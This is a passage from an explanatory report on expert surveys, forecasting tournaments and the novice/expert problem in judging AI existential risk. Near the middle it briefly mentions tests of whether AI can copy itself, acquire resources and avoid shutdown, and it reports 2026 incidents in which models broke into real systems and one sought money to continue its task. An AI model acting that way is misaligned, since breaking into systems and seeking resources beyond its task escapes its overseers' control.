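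Respondents also reported how well they knew the ideas behind the case for danger. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it fairly well or better. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match the results.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

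Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. This could be true, but the correlation between familiarity and concern does not establish it. People who are already worried have a reason to read about safety, so concern may lead to knowledge. Safety researchers alone could also account for the whole pattern, because they know the terms and chose the job partly out of concern.

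For example, suppose that 90 ordinary researchers answer a survey. Of these, 30 know the concept and 60 don't, and 40% of each group are worried, which is 12 people and 24 people. Now add 10 safety researchers, who all know the concept and are all worried. Among those who know the concept, 22 out of 40 (55%) are now worried, compared with 24 out of 60 (40%) among those who don't. The gap is 15 percentage points, even though knowing the concept changed nobody's view. In Field's survey, 29% of people familiar with instrumental convergence agreed that AIs will be tools, compared with 41% of the others, a gap of 12 points.

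Only 9.3% of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship in which Field took part. Their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people with extreme views can noticeably affect correlations in a sample this small, and they are far too few to show what safety researchers in general believe.

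The same data could support the opposite conclusion. The respondents most worried about catastrophe were slightly less familiar with technical concepts in machine learning. A sceptic could argue that they would worry less if they understood the systems better, an inference no weaker than Field's. Familiarity with a term also may not reflect familiarity with the idea. Half of the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, although most of them knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence by name.

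Field ran a small experiment to test whether knowledge causes concern. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, including an excerpt from Russell on the dangers and an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for Field to rule out chance, and very different passages had similar effects. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes of reading can teach people only a little.

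Non-response makes all the percentages uncertain. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference, and about 10% replied. Unlike Grace, Field has no evidence about how respondents differed from non-respondents, and acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The finding that most machine learning researchers did not know the main terms of safety research would probably hold in a better sample, since having too many people interested in safety would make researchers look more familiar with the terms than they are.

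### Experts on particular risks

The largest recent study of experts' views on the dangers of AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a much shorter period. It questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates with their reasons, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their own. The method helps to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, and anonymity makes it easier to contradict someone famous. But answers after the first round are not independent, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had not seen each other's answers.

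The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or weapons design, and the figure for AI used in cyberattacks and weapons was 21%. The experts estimated that cost-effective precautions would reduce both to about 12%, and would lower the figure for misaligned AI by about 8 percentage points to 9%.

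These numbers are much higher than the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, and they cover a far shorter period. The main reason is the definition of "catastrophic", which here includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. An expert could expect AI-enabled fraud to pass that threshold by 2030 and still rule out human extinction. The study therefore has little to do with existential catastrophe, and it is a misreading to cite it as evidence that experts expect one.

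The figures are also averages across the panel, and a minority with very high estimates can raise an average a lot. If a fifth of a panel answered 80% and everyone else answered 7%, the average would be about 22%, though four out of five members thought the risk much lower. Each expert estimated only the risks in their own area, and people who specialise in a danger may have chosen it because they think it serious. The order changed when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, with overreliance on AI eighth as a concern but twentieth by estimated severity.

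Saeri and colleagues warn that the estimates summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. They also caution against combining the 18 risks to conclude that some catastrophe is nearly certain. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the same event could count under several headings, as when someone uses an AI with dangerous capabilities to launch a cyberattack. At the extreme, if all 18 descriptions referred to one event, the combined probability would still be 10%.

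The study is more useful for comparing risks. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities alongside competition between developers, the concentration of power and false information. In recent years, Etzioni has warned about faked media, and Yampolskiy about a race to build superintelligence. Most of the panel evidently did not think either worry ruled out the other.

### AI company staff and the public

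Selection is most clearly a problem in surveys of the people who build the most advanced systems. In August, Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults for *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Anthropic reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so a higher opinion of current models does not fully explain the staff's greater optimism.

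Inside knowledge and wishful thinking could both explain the gap. The staff work with unreleased models, see results before anyone else, and know how quickly the last few generations improved. They also chose to join a company whose purpose is to build powerful AI, many of them own part of it, and they work with colleagues who made the same choice. Each explanation would push the figure up, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

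The question was also only about capability, so the answers do not show whether Anthropic's staff are reassured or alarmed about what such a machine would do. Inferring either from the answers would repeat the mistake Etzioni made in 2016.

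## Forecasting tournaments and the record of past predictions

Participants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for precisely defined events, exchange reasons, revise their forecasts, and, unlike survey respondents, receive a score when each question resolves.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. The rule rewards honesty. If you believe an event is 70% likely, saying so gives you an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30.

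The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used scored tournaments to identify superforecasters, people with top records on questions about elections, prices and protests over a year or two. Extinction is a much less suitable subject for such tournaments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on extinction forecasts comes slowly and that short-range questions to stand in for them are hard to find.

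### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger ran a tournament on the subject through their Forecasting Research Institute. It lasted from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) lists the participants as 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other dangers and 89 superforecasters.

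Karger described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts privately, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored for decades, the organisers also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

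These were the median forecasts for events by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |

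Specialists in the relevant danger gave the figures in the first, second and last rows of the experts' column. Both groups rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction on the list, but the AI experts' figure was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

The agreement about asteroids shows that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. For natural disasters, forecasters can start from how often they happened in the past. They have no record of earlier machines that outthought their makers, and Mandel calls this an extreme version of the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which past cases a new one belongs with. The AI experts also disagreed more among themselves about extinction from AI than the superforecasters or the other experts did, and their 3% is the middle of a very wide range.

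The two groups disagreed more about what capable machines would do to the world than about whether they would exist. The experts' median date for an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

Neither group was a random sample. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. That probably raised the experts' figure. Karger points out that selection could also have worked the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take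 part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real.

Small probabilities are also hard to express. Among college graduates whom Karger's team surveyed, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million once they saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only "very unlikely" by any of these figures. By the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried this on superforecasters or AI experts, so nobody knew how much of the gap between 0.38% and 3% would remain if the question were worded differently.

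### How little the debate changed

During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, which took it further from the experts' original estimate. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that the debate explains even the experts' change, since news about AI safety could have reassured them during the same period.

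Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they didn't risk an embarrassing score. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

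The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks the danger begins only when machines surpass people should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because misjudging what other participants believe is a mistake regardless of what is true about AI.

The format may also have been at fault. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Karger recalls an expert who cited Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster who dismissed them as one philosopher's opinion, after which the two made no progress.

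### Which group came closer on AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* (2025), the organisers report the probability that each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
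| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts came closer on all four, though progress surprised them as well. They gave between about two and four times as much probability to each outcome. These results are far from independent, because all four reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. They can fairly be read as one test, which the experts passed convincingly. Multiplying the results together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the four were independent.

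The climate questions suggest that some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism about technology. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than superforecasters did.

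Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither typically beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. However, many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which makes the "no change" rule look more reliable than it is. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

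### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive debate. According to its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. Eleven were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

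The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual, as extinction or a collapse that leaves the population tiny or destitute for at least a million years. An outcome in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control of their future to machines would not count. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Not all of this change came from argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

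Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The organisers therefore asked both sides for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. The best shared crux was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the median pair's gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

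An example from the study helps to explain why a good crux can have so little effect. A concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain reassuring event by 2030 at 20%. Their estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). People's estimates already allow for the evidence they expect to see, so only a surprise can change them much. Even if the reassuring event happened, this participant's estimate would still be 50 times the typical sceptic's.

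The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance that an evaluator would report those dangerous abilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a report would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That would still be far below the other side's estimate. The 2026 incidents, in which models broke into real systems and one looked for money to continue its task, are relevant to this question, but it requires all three abilities.

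Other cruxes mattered mainly to one group. The concerned group would have responded most to news about whether researchers could align AI with human intentions, and the sceptics to news of lethal new technologies or AI systems that harmfully sought power. Faster progress in AI's abilities would not have changed either group's views much. Both already expected AI to exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

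The sceptics and the concerned group also came close to agreeing about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. This question covered a broader range of bad outcomes than the one about 2100, which accounts for some of the agreement. Timing seems to account for much of the rest. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

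If the risk were constant, a 30% chance over a thousand years would imply a chance of nearly 3% by 2100, far more than the 0.12% the sceptics gave for the narrower catastrophe. They evidently placed most of the danger in later centuries, when society would have had longer to prepare. They still considered it real, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They were therefore much closer to Russell on whether the danger is real than on when it will come. Their thousand-year figure deserves little weight as a measurement, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

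The organisers traced the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after people arrived. Both are facts about the past, and the two groups disagree over which is the better guide to AI. The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either outlook is among experts.

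### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI's risks. For each conclusion, the models listed the stated and unstated premises and sorted them into present facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and values. They then compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments in pairs to find the basic points on which each pair conflicted.

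For existential risk, the results were:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects many good AI systems to restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure.

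The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the models are unlikely to have invented arguments outright. The main finding also fits the paired study, where hidden differences in values had eight weeks to emerge. If Koçak and colleagues are right, better evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, but a good deal of that evidence does not exist yet.

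### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also questions a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

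The assumption makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be. The superforecasters put the chance that such AI arrives this century at 80%, and the experts gave a similar figure. If the experts' figure was also 80%, their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%. That would happen in about 2057, based on a straight line between the dates they gave.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a nearer-term question. They predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. The two panels had different members and answered different questions, so this reversal doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds, but it is evidence against treating superforecasters as permanently sceptical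 about AI. The later panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs, and by December models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their reliability may still have been below 80%, but the experts' date already looks late.

### Predictions that failed in both directions

Both sides cite famous mistaken predictions to support their view. Russell often cites Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, while walking in London, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases two or more neutrons, which go on to hit other atoms.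 The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what will soon be possible in their own field. Szilard's walk alone did not solve the problem, because he did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction. The answer depended on the splitting of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938.

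Nuclear physics also offers an example of an overly optimistic prediction. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. By 1975 nobody had built a fusion reactor that produced more energy than it used.

AI has its own examples of both mistakes:

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
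|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | 1985 | Still not true in 2026 |
| Vinge, 1993: people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Not by that date |
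| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, 1997: it may take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go | About 2097 | AlphaGo beat a leading champion in 2016 |

Simon and Newell were among the founders of AI, as was Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. All three were among the best-informed people of their day, and they were wrong by decades. Sceptics can fairly cite them as a reason to doubt confident predictions of dates. But Simon and Newell were right that a machine would win at chess, so their record doesn't support the view that AI will never do what its advocates expect.

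Vinge's prediction is harder to judge, because he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this kind of argument back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The closeness of that date to recent advances in AI is a poor reason to trust extrapolations from coal statistics, because when enough people make predictions, some will land near a notable date by luck.

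Recent scored forecasts, including the tournament's AI questions, have mostly erred by underestimating AI. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. Karger thought in September 2024 that both figures would turn out too low. These underestimates come from a few questions about software during a period of exceptional investment, and the promises of the 1960s overestimated AI just as consistently, so the recent record doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate it.

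Memorable errors are also a biased sample. Suppose that eminent scientists dismiss 100 proposed inventions and five of them arrive within ten years. Writers retell those five stories for generations and ignore the 95 correct dismissals. A reader who hears only the famous cases will conclude that expert scepticism is worthless, when it was right 95% of the time. Someone who collects only broken promises about AI will make the opposite mistake. A tournament corrects for this bias by choosing the predictions before anyone knows how they turn out and then counting all of them. Even so, a 5% error rate in such dismissals would be a good reason to prepare for an invention that could kill everyone.

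### What short questions can show about unprecedented ones

A good record on short-term questions shows that a forecaster handles evidence sensibly and does not habitually exaggerate. For AI, it may also show that they understood how quickly the systems were improving. In the tournament, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk by 2100.

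People who disagree about AI in 2100 often agree about next year. Karger found that the participants most and least worried about AI had made similar short-range forecasts, and he compares the problem of separating their views to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI to rise from 100 by 10 points a year, and another expects it to rise by 10% a year. They predict 120 and 121 after two years, which is too close for most tests to separate, but 600 and about 11,700 after fifty years.

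Another reason is that the short-term questions concern different things. A test score does not show what goals a more capable machine would have, or whether people could recover from its first serious failure. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two sides disagree on these kinds of questions.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help settle which forecast of extinction risk was better. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and survival would be almost no evidence for either one. Humanity's chance of surviving AI until 2100 is 99.62% if the superforecasters' 0.38% risk is correct and 97% if the experts' 3% is correct, so survival is only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' view as on the experts'.

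The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view of the pace of AI by nine to one, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups thought he probably would not.

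## How a non-specialist can judge between experts

Surveys and tournaments show how far experts disagree about AI, but a reader who cannot judge the subject still has to decide how much to trust each side. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's arguments
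- whether other experts agree
- how the people who certify experts appraise them, for example by awarding degrees and posts
- what interests and biases might distort their views
- how often they have been right before

A novice can use this evidence without following the experts' reasoning. For example, a patient who knows nothing about cancer can still find out that one of two doctors has never treated it.

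*Misplaced trust in expertise* distinguishes fake experts, who lack the competence they claim, from rogue experts, who have it but systematically give unreliable advice. Epistemic trespassers can also mislead a novice by speaking with authority outside their own field. None of the nine main participants in the AI dispute is a fake expert, and calling one of them a rogue would assume an answer to the dispute. The charge of trespassing is more useful because a novice can often see which field someone trained in.

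### Which expertise each question needs

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, which medical trials did not support. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert trespassing on another field, but argues that most trespassing is harder to spot. It happens when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields and someone answers it with only their own. For example, working out what killed the dinosaurs requires geologists, climatologists and oceanographers as well as palaeontologists.

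All six questions about AGI and superintelligence are like this to some degree.

| Question | Knowledge it needs | Nearest specialists among the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine match human thought in principle? | Philosophy of mind, logic, theory of computation | Chalmers, Bringsjord, Boden |
| Will anyone build one? | AI engineering, cognitive science, economics of research | Russell, McDermott, Etzioni, Boden |
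| When? | Forecasting, measurement of AI's progress | None |
| Would machines go far beyond us? | AI research, economics of innovation | Russell, McDermott and Etzioni, for AI research only |
| Would that be dangerous? | Safety research, AI engineering, the politics of companies and states | Russell, Yampolskiy, Bostrom, Dafoe |
| Does it deserve work now? | Ethics, public policy, knowledge of competing dangers | Bostrom, Dafoe |

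Experts in both camps can be accused of making claims outside their expertise. Bostrom and Chalmers are philosophers who write about what engineers will be able to build. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist, but his case for a moratorium depends partly on how companies and governments behave. Among the sceptics, McDermott ranked environmental catastrophe and nuclear war as greater threats than AI, which requires knowledge of all three. Boden was a cognitive scientist who predicted that building artificial general intelligence would cost too much. Etzioni has spent a career building AI systems, which gives him good evidence about what current systems get wrong but much weaker evidence about what their successors will do in fifty years.

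Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as most people would say of astrology. A sceptic could say this about superintelligence research, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. But Ballantyne warns that researchers are often too quick to dismiss work they do not take part in. Many machine learning researchers do not know the main concepts of safety research.

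Another defence is that the expert's own field settles the question. Bringsjord and Yampolskiy come closest to claiming this, since both argue from the theory of computation, but in both cases the mathematics is not enough to prove their conclusions.

The remaining defence is that skills transfer. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. The principle transferred because it applied at both depths. Similarly, a philosopher's training helps in judging whether Chalmers's conclusion follows from his premises. It is less clear that Bostrom's principles about rational agents apply to language models, which do not always behave like agents with a single goal. Levy and Varley add in *Mind the guardrails* that a justified trespasser needs a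 good sense of how, and to whom, to defer, as well as relevant skills and evidence.

Experts writing outside their field can limit themselves to conditional claims. The philosopher David Chalmers does this when he argues that superintelligence will come if human-level AI does and nothing prevents the next steps. A non-specialist can give his view a lot of weight on whether one step would lead to the next, and look to engineers and economists on whether each step will happen.

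Perhaps nobody is fully an expert on how a superintelligence would behave. Goldman separates a field's main questions from secondary ones about what evidence and arguments exist, and he reserves the strong sense of "expert" for people who know a substantial number of truths about both. Bostrom and Russell know the arguments about superintelligence well, but nobody has been able to check their conclusions against a real one. They deserve more trust than a layperson on this subject, but less than an astronomer does on eclipses.

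### Arguments and credentials

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate without understanding all of it. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other never does the same, the first probably knows the subject better. By this test, Dafoe and Russell did better than Etzioni in 2016, because Etzioni did not answer their objection that he had never asked his survey respondents about danger. But Thorstad did better than Bostrom on the history of computer chips, and Guerzhoy found a gap in the supposed proof that learning cannot produce AGI. The test works well for comparing particular arguments, but neither camp wins all of them.

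It also has two weaknesses. Goldman warns that quick and polished answers may show only that someone is a practised debater. The other weakness is that whoever writes last seems to win. Chalmers's 2012 article replied to 26 commentators at once, and Russell chose which objections to answer in his own book. Boden and McDermott have died and can no longer reply.

A novice can also ask whether an expert's confidence fits the reasons given. *Misplaced trust in expertise* compares two astronomers who were wrong about Mars. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on its surface, a reasonable mistake given the telescopes of his day. Percival Lowell later insisted that intelligent aliens had dug them as irrigation canals. His contemporaries could already see that this claim was unwarranted. Yampolskiy's 99% and Boden's "sheer fantasy" go well beyond the arguments behind them. Russell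 calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable", which is much closer to what his arguments support. This is a reason to trust his judgement more than theirs, though a cautious speaker can still be wrong.

Credentials hardly help to separate the experts, because all nine have held posts at well-known universities and there is no degree in superintelligence. Consulting people who appraise experts leaves the reader to decide which appraisers to trust, since safety researchers would rate Bostrom more highly than many engineers would. The superforecasters' scored records are a partial exception, but they mostly cover short-range questions.

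### When agreement adds nothing

The agreement of other experts is strong evidence only if they would have noticed a mistake. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence to his word, however many followers he has.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, which tells a person how to change a credence when evidence arrives. Suppose experts A and B both believe a claim H. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the odds after hearing from both experts are:

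prior odds × P(A believes H, if H is true) / P(A believes H, if H is false) × P(B agrees with A, if H is true) / P(B agrees with A, if H is false)

If B is as likely to agree with A when the claim is false as when it is true, the last fraction equals 1 and B's agreement does not change the odds. Suppose a novice starts at even odds, and each expert working alone would be right 80% of the time.

| Evidence | Multiplier from B | Novice's credence in H |
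|---|---|---|
| A alone | – | 80% |
| A, and B who always copies A | 1 | 80% |
| A, and B who copies A half the time | 1.5 | 86% |
| A, and B who judges independently | 4 | 94% |

People on each side of the AI debate share sources. Many on the worried side have read Bostrom, Dafoe was an associate of Bostrom's institute, and many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetings. Among sceptics, many AI researchers learned caution from the same broken promises and from funding cuts such as those that followed a critical British government report in 1973. A large group on either side should therefore count as fewer independent opinions than it has members.

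Experts who share a source can still judge its claims independently. Goldman points out that B's agreement with A counts if B examined A's reasons, looked for objections and could have rejected the claim. Russell reached his view after a career in technical AI research and answers his colleagues' objections in detail, so his agreement with Bostrom adds more than agreement from another philosopher at Bostrom's institute would. Similarly, Boden and Etzioni came to their doubts with different training and partly for different reasons.

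Climate scientists have a formal way of finding out where they agree. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change meet repeatedly to argue through the evidence instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to probabilities and may set out rival interpretations. Bommasani, writing before the United Nations formed a scientific panel on AI, knew of no established process like this for AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, start one. He acknowledged that NeurIPS relies heavily on AI industry funding, so a non-specialist would have to ask about the interests behind any agreement reached there.

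### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a finding that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, since people with an interest in the result may choose questions and methods that favour it.

Companies that build AI have an interest in public doubt about its dangers, because doubt delays costly rules. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, recalls that the tobacco industry funded research to cultivate friendly experts and draw attention to rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. AI companies could use scepticism about superintelligence in the same way. It would suit them well because nobody can settle the question by observation, many respected academics are sincerely sceptical,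 and some of the world's richest companies would benefit. Academics may also have their own reasons to play the subject down, since wild predictions have embarrassed the field before and put its funding at risk.

People could use scepticism in this way, but that doesn't mean the sceptics named here argue in bad faith. Although Boden's doubts would have been convenient for AI companies, her claim that the machines those companies hoped to build would probably never exist was also bad publicity for them.

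People who warn of catastrophe have interests too. Research groups that study the danger depend on donors who take it seriously, and writers who predict the end of humanity get more attention than those who predict gradual change. Some of the loudest warnings now come from companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation of the AI industry and slower development. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion.

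The usual charge is "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can afford inspections and licences that would ruin a small rival. Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Rivals might dislike a plan because it would favour Anthropic or because it would restrain everybody, so their reaction does not show whether the charge is true.

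The charge also has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, since a company could exploit a real danger. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, holds both that AI needs regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

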